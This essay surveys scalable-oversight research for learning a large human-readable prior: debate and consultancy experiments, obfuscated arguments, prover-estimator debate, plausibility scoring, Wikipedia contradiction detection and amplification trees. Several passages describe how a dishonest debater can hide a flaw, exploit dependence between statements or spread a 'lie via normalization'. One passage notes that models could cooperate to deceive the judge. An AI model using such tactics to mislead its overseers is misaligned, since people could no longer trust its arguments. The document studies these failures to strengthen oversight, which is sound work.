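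Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the expert argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was correct 88 percent of the time. Judges mostly agreed with a single consultant, so they were more accurate overall with one than with a debate. But when the expert was wrong, judges noticed much more often in a debate. For Z, debate might therefore lower the average accuracy of predictions from a mostly honest model while helping judges notice when the model is wrong.

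Experiments from 2025 and 2026 study how debate works as the gap between judge and debaters changes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds a similar pattern on QuALITY, general truthfulness questions and logic puzzles, but almost no effect of model strength on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four kinds of oversight in that study, though all four did worse as the supervised model grew stronger. The 2026 paper examines debate as a source of training labels. Its judge sees the problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument. This is close to how developers would use debate to train a predictor on Z, except that the judge here can see the whole problem.

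Weak judges may do better when models try to agree than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the procedure raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percent on average compared with debate, but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. People judging arguments about a very large Z might well resemble the weakest judge. However, a consensus is little help if both models have overlooked the same passage.

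None of these later results replaces the human experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still relies on the three studies from 2023 and 2024 to compare debate with consultancy. It also points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, as most users do, is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### How little the judge has to check

In the experiments, judges read whole transcripts. In theory, they could read much less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider reasoning with T steps, each of which a person could check. One model writes out every step. The other reads them all and points to one it considers wrong, and the person checks only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. proved that the number of human judgments needed stays constant as T grows, while the honest model's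 work grows only slightly faster than T. An argument from passages in Z to a prediction could have a million steps and still need a person to check only a few of them.

The proof assumes that a complete argument exists that people could check in full, given enough time, even though nobody does so. It also assumes that the models predict very accurately what people would say about each step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this may credit the models with too much ability. The first assumption is a serious restriction for Z. An experienced doctor, for example, can often recognise an illness without being able to write down an argument that would convince a layperson.

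Human judgments also vary from one person to the next, and small errors can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a number K to measure how much these differences and errors can affect the result. If K is 5, moving every judgment by one percentage point can move the final probability by at most five percentage points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so debate saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps. With 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100.

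This describes how the amount of human judgment grows, not how large it is. The paper's protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step even when K is 1. The constants behind that number are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits the judge has to inspect. It considers a computation built from s logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the address of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. For a billion billion gates this comes to 63 bits, and doubling the size of the computation adds one more. The judge can't do much better, since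 an answer that depends on all n bits of the input requires inspecting at least log₂ n bits.

By this measure, the length of Z hardly matters. But the result applies only to precisely specified computations and debaters with unlimited computing power. A person reading English also needs far more than 63 bits to understand one step of an argument, let alone decide whether it is sound.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

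The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because it guarantees that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater can't. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, in which the debaters opened up one part of an argument at a time instead of writing it all out. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that both sides knew it was wrong but not where the flaw was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

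Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a quick mathematical test that the number is not prime, so at least one half of the argument must be false. But the honest debater can't say which half without knowing where the factors are, and there is no publicly known practical way to find them. The dishonest debater can answer that the proof behind the quick test must also contain an error somewhere. Each side now has a long argument in which nearly every step the judge might check is correct.

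Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to recognise this particular trick, but they constructed less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. To construct one, a debater supports a false answer with a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to make the original answer look reasonable.

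They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when a tenth of the steps are false, a judge who checked 29 steps at random would find a false one about 95 percent of the time.

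The problem was part of the reason for studying imitative generalization. Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, and suggested that learning the prior might help people trust the second kind. A good Z could state in one sentence a pattern that a debater would otherwise need thousands of steps to establish, so honest arguments could be short and judges could be suspicious of long ones. This depends on how Z is written. If Z described the genetics of fur in detail but had no entry on huskies, even an honest debater would need a long derivation to label a photo of one.

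*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops efficient protocols with one model in place of two debaters, also names obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept two models but changed what the second has to do:

1. The first model, the prover, divides its argument into a few smaller claims.
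2. The second, the estimator, gives probabilities for those claims without having to find a flaw.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

The prover earns points according to how far off the estimator was, provided it named the right direction.

Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and still assign the whole argument no chance of being sound. The prover has no reliable way to show that the 90 percent estimate is wrong for any particular claim, so making an argument with a flaw that it can't locate itself gives it no advantage.

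A dishonest estimator could also obstruct an honest prover by lowering the probability of ten true claims by ten points each and then declaring that one of them is probably false. To rule this out, the proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the claims can have only a small effect on the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If every claim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of being wrong.

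- An argument that fails if any one of ten claims is false has a ρ of 10.
- If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4.

The difference affects how many human judgments are needed. With d rounds of division, developers need roughly ρ to the power of d debates to get a useful training signal, and each debate ends with a human judgment. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. Dividing an argument into more claims at once would shorten the process, but the bound on the estimator's computation grows eightfold or more with each extra claim, so ten claims multiply it by more than a billion.

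Prover-estimator debate therefore solves only part of the problem. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but loses accuracy. Its guarantee also covers only average results in training, so individual debates can still end in a wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a good estimator of limited size exists, but their method of constructing it needs the correct answers, so the proof does not show that ordinary training would find one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

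### When a few passages are not enough

Some predictions depend on many weak facts. Suppose 2,000 passages in Z bear on a forecast, and each independently shifts the log odds by 0.05 nats. If 1,100 of them favour "yes" and 900 favour "no", together they favour "yes" by 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to one. A debate of 2,000 words has room for only 20 passages of 100 words. If each model quotes ten good passages for its side, the judge has no reason to prefer either answer.

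A random sample would be fairer, but the judge would again need about 400 passages to tell a 55 percent share from an even split. Those passages total 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading. At that rate, 100,000 judgments would take 140 working years instead of seven. A neural network can combine thousands of small effects without this difficulty, because much of its computation is addition of this kind.

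The models could instead argue about the totals and settle them by repeated halving, as with counts of examples in D. This works if each passage has a clear effect of its own. It fails if 300 of the passages report the same study, because the judge then has to know how they are related to interpret the count. The theory of doubly-efficient debate leads to a similar limit. If an answer depends on the majority of n human judgments, each close to a toss-up, K is about 0.8 times the square root of n. The number of judgments in the debate then grows in proportion to n, and the saving disappears. Lopsided evidence is much easier to handle, as the drug example shows.

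A single passage can also mislead if another one changes its meaning. Suppose Z contains the sentence "The factory's output doubles every two years", but a note 900 pages later restricts all growth figures to the period before a fire. A model arguing for a high forecast would quote only the first sentence. Debate is designed for this situation, since the opponent can win by quoting the note, but the opponent must first find it. In 46 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and poor choice of quotations was also the usual cause of error in Khan and colleagues' debates. Those debaters had the complete story, which was only about 5,000 words long.

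Two copies of one model may well overlook the same note. They might also both notice it and not mention it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced models could cooperate to deceive the judge.

Overlooked notes are easier to correct on D than on D*. The answers for D are on record, so a bad prediction lowers the document's score, and the search can raise the score by moving the note next to the sentence it restricts. But if every question in D concerns the years before the fire, the note never affects the score, and the search does not favor documents that put it where a debater would find it. The first predictions to go wrong will then be on D*, where nobody can check them.

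## Scoring the plausibility of the whole document

A labeller can predict a dog's breed after reading only the entries on similar dogs, but a plausibility score has to cover every entry. A false claim about tomatoes makes the whole document less plausible, even though it doesn't affect predictions about huskies. People can read only a small part of Z at a time, so *Notes on learning the prior* suggests that scoring its plausibility may be a much bigger problem than making predictions with it.

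### Every statement true at once

Read literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. For a document made up of statements s₁ to s_N, that is

Prior(Z) = P(s₁ and s₂ and … and s_N).

Long documents get low scores on this reading even when people are almost sure of each sentence. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a million such statements, it is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

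The problem seems less serious in terms of log probabilities. Each statement lowers the log probability of Z by 0.001 nats, so a thousand statements lower it by 1 nat and a million by 1,000. A statement is worth including in Z if it improves the fit to the whole of D by more than 0.001 nats. This small penalty on length discourages padding.

Few people can tell a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999. Over a million statements, that difference changes the total from −1,000 nats to −100, whereas a difference of 15 nats was enough to decide the husky example. Much of this error cancels when two candidate documents share most of their statements, because the same misjudgments enter both totals. It doesn't cancel when the documents cover different subjects or differ greatly in length.

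These calculations also assume that the statements are independent. If all 1,000 were true or false together, the probability of the whole would be 0.999 instead of 0.37. Real documents fall somewhere in between, so the score depends on how strongly their statements are correlated.

A contradiction lowers the score far more. Two incompatible statements cannot both be true, so a document that contains them has a probability of zero and a log probability of minus infinity. On the literal reading, a library with one such pair scores below a blank page, however well it helps people predict.

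### Paying for confidence

Christiano's own version, in which Z is a probability distribution and the penalty is its distance from the person's prior beliefs, is more forgiving. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σ Z(h) × log [ Z(h) / Prior(h) ],

where h runs over the possibilities, and Z(h) and Prior(h) are the probabilities that the document and the person give to each. A document that repeats what the person already believes costs nothing. It pays only for being more confident than the person, or confident about something else.

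| The person's belief beforehand | What Z claims | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% sure of a statement | The statement is true | 0.001 |
| 99.9% sure of a statement | 99.9% sure | 0 |
| 50% sure of a statement | 90% sure | 0.37 |
| 50% sure of a statement | The statement is true | 0.69 |
| A number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 | It is between 2 and 3 | 2.3 |
| A number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 | It lies in a given interval 0.01 wide | 6.9 |

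The last two rows could describe a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. A range from 2 to 3 covers a tenth of what the person thought possible, so its penalty is log 10, or 2.3 nats. An interval 0.01 wide covers a thousandth, so its penalty is log 1,000, which is 4.6 nats larger. The more precise figure gets a better overall score if it improves the predictions on D by more than 4.6 nats in total. With 1,000 relevant questions, an average gain of 0.005 nats per question would be enough.

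On this reading, the thousand near-certain statements that added a penalty of 1 nat before add none, as long as Z assigns them no higher probability than the person does. According to Barnes, a search that used this distance as its penalty would also produce the beliefs that a perfect Bayesian would hold after studying all of D.

Contradictions remain a problem, though. If one chapter puts the reproduction number between 2 and 3 and another puts it between 4 and 5, Z doesn't describe a single distribution, so the formula doesn't apply until someone settles the conflict. The distance also becomes infinite if Z assigns nonzero probability to something the person considers impossible.

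People also can't add up the penalties for separate claims. Suppose a person is certain that two neighbouring towns have the same reproduction number. A document that agrees, and puts both numbers between 2 and 3, gets a single penalty of 2.3 nats. Scoring the two claims separately and adding the results would give 4.6. Whichever reading developers choose, the score depends on how the claims are related.

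### Judging one change at a time

A commenter on Barnes's post had no idea how to assign a prior probability, even in theory, to all of the many claims Z will contain taken together. The commenter argued that building up that probability from the parts of Z would fail because the parts may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Three ordinary claims are enough to show what such an interaction looks like:

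- The mine exported copper every month last year.
- All the mine's exports leave through the harbour.
- The harbour was closed throughout last January.

Any two of these three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so someone who scored them individually or in pairs would miss the contradiction.

Barnes replied that amplification could help people, who would only need to judge whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. Barnes added that this helped "a bit" but was unsure how serious an obstacle remained.

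The reply has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose an edit replaces one statement, s, with another, s′, and leaves the rest of the document alone. Then

Prior(Z′) / Prior(Z) = P(s′ | rest) / P(s | rest).

When two versions of Z differ in only one statement, the probability of the rest, which nobody knows how to estimate, cancels out of the comparison. But people still have to judge the two versions of the statement given everything else in Z.

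In a document of a million statements, checking every pair for conflicts would take about 500 billion checks, or nearly 700,000 working years at ten seconds each. Checking one edited statement against the others takes only a million checks, but that is still about 2,800 hours, more than a working year, and a search makes many edits. If the search changed each statement once, the checks would take about 1.4 million working years, twice as long as checking every pair in a finished document. These figures leave out conflicts like the one about the mine. To find those, someone would have to compare the edited statement with every pair of other statements, which again takes about 500 billion checks.

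Edits that improve one term of the objective and worsen the other are harder to evaluate. If an edit improves the fit to D by 20 nats but makes Z less plausible, developers need to know how much less. They usually infer the size of a difference in plausibility from how often judges agree on which version is more plausible. Under the standard assumption, 73 percent of judges would prefer a version that is more plausible by 1 nat. At 5 nats, about one judge in 150 would disagree, and at 15 nats fewer than one in three million. A few dozen judges would therefore be unanimous whether the difference was 15 nats or 150. Developers could measure large differences by comparing a series of intermediate versions, but that requires more judgments.

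People also make systematic mistakes about combined claims. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, 142 students read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judges might similarly rate Z as more plausible after a fitting detail is added, although adding a claim can never make the whole more probable. A search could then raise Z's score by filling it with convincing details. Software could prevent the simplest case by not letting the score rise when an edit only adds text, but the same bias could affect edits that replace one claim with a more detailed one.

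All of this assumes that people have opinions about the individual statements, as they do about dog breeds. Barnes told AXRP that if someone wrote out everything AlphaFold knows as text, a reader would have "no idea of what's going on". If the reader gave every statement a probability of 50 percent, each would add a penalty of 0.69 nats, whether it was sensible or absurd. The plausibility score would then measure little except length, and people could no longer use it to rule out a protein-folding equivalent of the white-pixel rule.

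### Finding contradictions in a real library

An edit about huskies probably doesn't need checking against a million other statements. If a model could find the 20 or so that matter, the check would take minutes. Researchers could test how well this works on Wikipedia, a very large collection of claims that nobody has read in full.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find inconsistencies in Wikipedia. Given a single fact from Wikipedia, a language model searches for related passages, checks whether any contradict the fact, and uses what it finds to search again. It also looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to distinguish people or places with the same name. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, and a person checks the evidence.

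In one case, CLAIRE checked a claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Many passages could confirm the date, and an ordinary fact-checker would stop at the first. But a table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

To estimate how common such conflicts are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something elsewhere, a rate of 3.3 percent with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. They treated the rate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 38 and 122 million contradictory facts.

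On the literal reading, then, Wikipedia would have a plausibility score of zero, and so would almost any library of similar size. The literal reading is therefore useless for choosing between real libraries. Many of the conflicts are minor. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55 percent concerned numbers, and 23 percent were numbers that differed by exactly one, often dates. Christiano's version could avoid many of these if Z gave a range of two or three years where its sources disagree.

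Contradictions also affect conditional predictions. Semnani and colleagues examined a fact-checking benchmark that labels claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. For 7.3 percent of the claims labelled supported, another article contradicted the evidence, so the correct label depended on which article the checker read. If Z had the same fault, two debaters could quote it accurately to support opposite answers, and the judge would have no way to decide what Z implies.

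Searching for relevant passages greatly reduces the work. Annotators read an average of 21 passages before they labelled a fact as consistent. At ten seconds a passage, that takes three and a half minutes, compared with 2,800 hours to check an edit against a million statements. A million edits would take about 29 working years to check, instead of 1.4 million.

The saving makes the result less certain. One conflicting passage proves that a fact is inconsistent, but proving that a fact is consistent would require reading the whole encyclopedia, which Semnani and colleagues considered infeasible. They labelled a fact consistent when nobody had found a conflict. If 3.3 percent of the statements in a million-statement document were in conflict and a detector caught 99 percent of them, it would still miss 330.

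Without human help, CLAIRE was far less accurate than that. On a test set of 478 facts, chosen because they were more likely than most to be inconsistent, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for calling every fact consistent. Given one inconsistent fact and one consistent fact, it scored the inconsistent one higher about 75 percent of the time. It confused people who shared a name and treated figures from different years as conflicting. These results came from GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so automatic detection has probably improved a great deal.

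Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65 percent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than when they could use any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. Each editor spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another without it. Earlier trials had suggested that people are good at recognising a contradiction but slow to find the pages that reveal it, so having the system find the pages and people judge them suits Z well.

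However, only 2.7 percent of the conflicts that people confirmed were contradictions that a reader had to infer indirectly. Such contradictions may be rare in Wikipedia, or CLAIRE and its users may tend to miss them. The contradiction among the claims about the mine is of this kind, so a search for passages that conflict with any one claim might find nothing.

### Statements that shade into one another

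Removing every contradiction would still leave the problem of combining many judgments into one score. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving doubted that people could do this even with help from models. Irving, a co-inventor of debate and by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote the main notes in January 2021. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, published them the following year with comments and a discussion between Irving and Rohin Shah.

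Irving expected Z to be a neural network that produces statements on request, perhaps with a probability attached to each. Such a network can produce a great many statements that mean almost the same thing. One might be that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another might use "big" instead of "large", and a third might add that the husky is closely related to wolves. The network might also produce an unrelated statement, such as that tomatoes are usually red.

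In Irving's example, each statement has a probability of 0.9. Four versions of the husky statement have a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are nearly certain to be true or false together. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to about 0.8, since tomatoes have little to do with huskies. Multiplying all five probabilities as if they were independent would give 0.59. The error grows with the number of paraphrases. A hundred versions of the husky statement should lower the document's log-probability by about 0.1 nats, but multiplication would lower it by 10.5.

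The obvious remedy of counting each group of paraphrases only once is difficult to apply because the groups have no clear boundaries. Neural networks represent statements as points in a continuous space, and nearby points usually produce similar statements. One can therefore move from the statement about the husky to the one about the tomato in small steps, with each statement closely related to the one before. Any boundary along the way would separate two statements that are almost the same.

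*notes on learning the prior* points out that researchers have built such sequences with a language model, and that the sentences it produced were mostly grammatical. But halfway between two sentences, the model produced "i can't do it" and then, at the next step, "i can do it". A Z that asserted both would have a plausibility score of zero. If Z assigned them probabilities instead, the two probabilities would have to add up to one.

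These sequences rule out the convenient assumption that each statement depends on only a few others and is independent of the rest once those are known. A statement about huskies may be closely related to hundreds of others. A dishonest debater could exploit this by choosing statements that look independent but are not, and arguing that a good document is much less probable than it is. The debater could also pass off independent claims as paraphrases to make a bad document look more probable than it is.

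### What small groups of statements can miss

Irving still hoped that a weaker assumption might work, namely that people could calculate the probability of the whole document from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n. This would suit people because they can think through how two or three statements are related. Irving thought people already deal with complicated questions largely this way, by framing an argument around a few statements at a time.

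Smoothness alone need not defeat the idea, as the example of a drifting particle shows. If someone knows where the particle was at noon, its positions in the morning give no further information about the afternoon. The probability of its entire path therefore follows from pairs of successive positions, however short the intervals between them. A path with a million positions has about a million such pairs, which a person could check in 2,800 hours at ten seconds each. Irving hoped that well-chosen statements could separate the parts of Z in a similar way, but admitted having no clear idea how. Statements don't form a sequence as the particle's positions do. A statement about huskies, for example, is related to others about the biology of wolves, the history of sled racing and the price of dog food.

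Taken literally, the assumption is false. *notes on learning the prior* proves this with a fair four-sided die and two sets of three statements about a single roll:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The statements | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" |
| Probability of each statement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that any given two are true | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability that all three are true | 1/4 | 0 |

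In the first set, a roll of 1 makes all three statements true. In the second, each pair is true for a different roll, but no roll makes all three true. Someone who knew only the probability of every statement and every pair could not tell the two sets apart. Yet the log probability that all three statements are true is −1.4 nats for the first set and minus infinity for the second.

Checking larger groups of statements can still miss contradictions. For example, a document could have one statement for each of 99 fair coins, that the coin lands heads, and a hundredth statement that the total number of heads is odd. All 100 statements can be true together, because 99 is odd. If "odd" were changed to "even", they could not all be true. But any 99 of the statements have the same joint probability in both versions, so checking every group of up to 99 would not reveal the difference.

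Few documents will contain anything so contrived, and errors in ordinary documents may be much smaller. But there are still too many groups to check them all. A million statements form about 170 million billion groups of three, and checking them at ten seconds each would take more than 200 billion working years. People would therefore need to know which groups to check, as they do for the drifting particle.

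Shah thought ordinary debate could estimate the plausibility of the whole document. One debater claims that a document has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the other claims 10⁻²⁴. They narrow the disagreement to a single sentence by repeated halving, as with counts of examples in D, except that they judge each second half assuming the first is true. For a million sentences, this takes about 20 rounds. At the end, one debater might claim that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in Z changes this.

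Irving replied that a person judging one or two sentences at the end could recover the whole document's score only if the small-groups assumption was true. Shah agreed that a person couldn't judge the final sentence immediately, because its probability depends on everything else in Z, but expected the debaters to settle this by quoting the relevant parts. Neither could describe what such a debate would look like. Irving took this as some evidence that no workable version exists, or at least that finding one would take effort. The mine example supports Irving's caution, since a debater would need to find two other sentences, neither suspicious alone, and quote them together.

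Small checks can also miss an error spread thinly over the whole document. Irving called one version a "lie via normalization", after the requirement that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to one. For example, if an eruption occurred in one of 1,000 possible years, the model might give a probability of 5 percent whenever someone asks about a particular year. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the probabilities for all the years add up to 50. Comparing one year with another would not expose the error, because both probabilities are too high by the same factor.

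A random sample would reveal that the model's probabilities add up to more than 1. If the model gave an average of 5 percent for 20 years chosen at random, the estimated total would be 50 instead of 1, and training could push its answers down. Irving thought a working version of the method would have to include some such check. This was also a reason to think the method could add something to debate, where each argument covers only part of the alternatives.

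Irving took another example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could recommend the first policy in one debate and the second in another without contradicting itself in either. Hubinger suggested letting debaters point out what the opposing model would have said to a different question. This would catch the conflict over supply, because a debater can explain it in a few sentences. Hubinger acknowledged that this approach would fail if an inconsistency was spread over so many answers that no short summary could make it clear to a person.

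### How much error is safe

The small-groups assumption is not exactly true, and a powerful model might be able to exploit the error. Shah argued that as models become more intelligent and explore more arguments, they will eventually find deceptive ones that depend on the assumption being false. Shah saw three possible answers. Developers might rule out or block such arguments, show that a slightly wrong prior does little harm, or use larger groups of statements as models improve.

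Irving preferred a softer form of the first answer, but was unsure the method would work at all. An assumption can be slightly false without giving a clever opponent unlimited room to cheat. For example, computers round off numbers when they calculate, but mathematicians have proved that some procedures always give the exact answer to a problem very close to the original one. Even an infinitely intelligent opponent could not find inputs that break this guarantee. If developers knew how the small-groups assumption fails, they could add a safety margin that covers the failures and would not have to grow without limit as models improve. Shah found this reasonable.

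Nobody has yet proved such a limit for documents, and it would need extra conditions, because in the die example the error in log probability is infinite and no fixed margin could cover it. The margin also has to be small enough for the score to remain useful. If the approximation could be wrong by 100 nats when comparing two documents, developers could trust only differences larger than that, and the sensible description of a husky beat the white-pixel rule by only 15 nats. Errors in unrelated entries would cancel between those two documents, but errors in how the husky entry fits with the rest of Z would not.

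*notes on learning the prior* proposes research into which patterns of dependence make small groups misleading. Developers could then try to keep those patterns out of Z, or prove that every argument exploiting them has a much simpler counterargument. In a comment on that essay, Irving thought it would be hard for people to understand statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption. On this view, the model is safe only if the error from the assumption is smaller than the available safety margin, or if developers find another way to learn what the model knows and let it act only on the part that people can understand.

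## Splitting the evaluation into small pieces

If people can judge only a few statements at a time, developers have to choose which statements people see together. Amplification does this by dividing Z into passages and combining judgments of them into a judgment of the whole. As *notes on learning the prior* points out, any such recursive procedure has to end in arguments simple enough for a person to evaluate. The procedure can still take a lot of work, because a large Z needs many simple judgments, and it can go wrong wherever one judgment relies on a summary of another.

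### How amplification would score a document

Suppose developers want a plausibility score for a Z of a billion words. They could proceed as follows.

1. Split: a program cuts Z into a million passages of 1,000 words.
2. Judge the pieces: a person reads a passage, scores its plausibility, and writes a 100-word summary of the claims that might matter elsewhere.
3. Combine: another person reads ten of these summaries, looks for conflicts and overlaps, and gives a score and a new summary for all 10,000 words.
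4. Distil: developers train a model on such examples until it can score and summarize 10,000 words by itself.
5. Repeat: a person combines ten of the model's reports, which together cover 100,000 words, and the model trains on the result.

Each round of combining covers ten times as much text as the one before, so six rounds are enough for a billion words. The same procedure can produce conditional predictions if people ask what each passage implies about a question x. Most passages imply nothing about x, so people can skip them.

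Combining scores takes more than addition. For two passages A and B,

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B) + log [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ].

The last term corrects for how the passages are related. It is zero if they are independent and minus infinity if they contradict each other. For the two neighbouring towns with the same reproduction number, the separate scores add up to −4.6 nats and the correction is +2.3. Whoever combines the passages has to work out the correction from the summaries.

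In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification with an expert who split questions and combined the answers, an assistant model that answered the smaller questions, and a "human predictor" that imitated the expert. The expert answered a sample of questions with the assistant's help, and the predictor trained on the expert's decisions. At the same time, the predictor and the assistant together answered many more questions, and the assistant trained on those answers. The assistant began by answering at random, so the expert could get only the easiest questions right. Once the assistant had learned those, the expert could use it for slightly harder ones. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the assistant can still learn if ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one.

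The five test problems were small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The expert never saw the whole network and could only ask about single links and neighbours. The assistant learned each puzzle from 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the expert, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Needing so few consultations would save a lot of human time. But amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, which is well above the small overhead that ARC later asked for.

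The expert in these experiments was a hand-written program that already contained a correct way to split each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions. There is no known method for splitting up the judgment of how plausible a library-sized hypothesis is, as there is for calculating a distance in a network.

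### The size of the tree

The judgments form a tree. The bottom row has a million passages, the next has 100,000 nodes that each combine ten passages, and so on up to a single node at the top. That makes 1,111,111 nodes in seven rows. The table shows the human time for documents of three lengths, at ten minutes a node.

| Length of Z | Nodes | Hours if people judge every node | Nodes to recheck after one edit |
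|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 1,111 | 185 | 4 |
| 1 billion words | 1.1 million | 185,000 | 7 |
| 1 trillion words | 1.1 billion | 185 million | 10 |

One person could read a billion words straight through in about 70,000 hours, so the tree more than doubles the human work. In return, nobody has to keep more than about 1,000 words in mind, and the nodes are similar enough for a model to learn to judge them.

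If people label 10,000 nodes and a model learns to do the rest, the human time falls from 185,000 hours to about 1,700, which is less than one working year. Developers would do better to sample each row separately than to choose those nodes purely at random. Nine-tenths of all nodes are in the bottom row and only 111 are in the top three, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably include just one or two nodes from the top rows, which are where people have a chance to notice conflicts between distant parts of Z.

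The tree reduces the work even more during the search. An edit to one passage affects only the judgments of that passage and the nodes above it, seven in all, and leaves the other 1.1 million unchanged. A person can recheck those seven in 70 minutes. Rechecking after a million edits would still take about 580 working years, so models would have to do nearly all of it, but they would make seven million judgments instead of a trillion.

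A person can search for passages that conflict with an edited fact, as CLAIRE does on Wikipedia, in only three and a half minutes. But that search produces a list of conflicts, whereas the seven nodes produce a new score for the whole document. The score is correct only if the summaries include every interaction that matters.

### A document that nobody writes out

So far, Z has been a finished text that a program can cut up. Christiano suspected that a text expressing everything a strong model knows might be many orders of magnitude larger than the model. The proposed solution was to train a second model, Mz, to produce any part of Z on request, without writing out the whole text.

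In the simplest version, Mz takes a number i and returns the i-th word of Z. Christiano thought such flat text was unlikely to work because it would make Mz's task too hard. To return word number 600 billion, for example, Mz would have to infer from that number alone which sentence the word falls in and what the preceding chapters had established.

Christiano preferred to make Z a tree of objects that unpack into simpler objects. Each object has a short text that a person can understand in about five seconds, with gaps that other objects fill. The top object for huskies might read "a dog with this coat, this build and this history", and a person would open the coat part to learn more about it. Mz then has to take only one step at a time, from an object to its parts.

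If each object can have up to 1,000 parts, three steps of unpacking can produce a billion pieces of text. Reading them all at five seconds each would take almost 700 working years, but following one branch from top to bottom takes 20 seconds.

This design also lets models work with representations that people can't read. Developers train an encoder to turn an object and its parts into a short code, and a decoder to reverse the process. The overseer compares the original with the reconstruction and judges whether it is good enough. A model can then calculate with the codes, and the overseer can decode any of them. Several layers of codes can represent a very large object very compactly. However, each layer drops some detail, and the overseer's judgments train the encoder to drop whatever the overseer doesn't expect to need.

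Christiano wanted to search over compact codes instead of texts. Mz would take a code z along with each request, and each value of z would stand for a different document. To train Mz, people helped by amplification would propose documents and changes to them, and Mz would learn to imitate their proposals. Developers would also train models to estimate plausibility and make conditional predictions directly from z. These models would query Mz when they needed a particular part of the document. Developers would then search for the z that scores highest on the usual objective.

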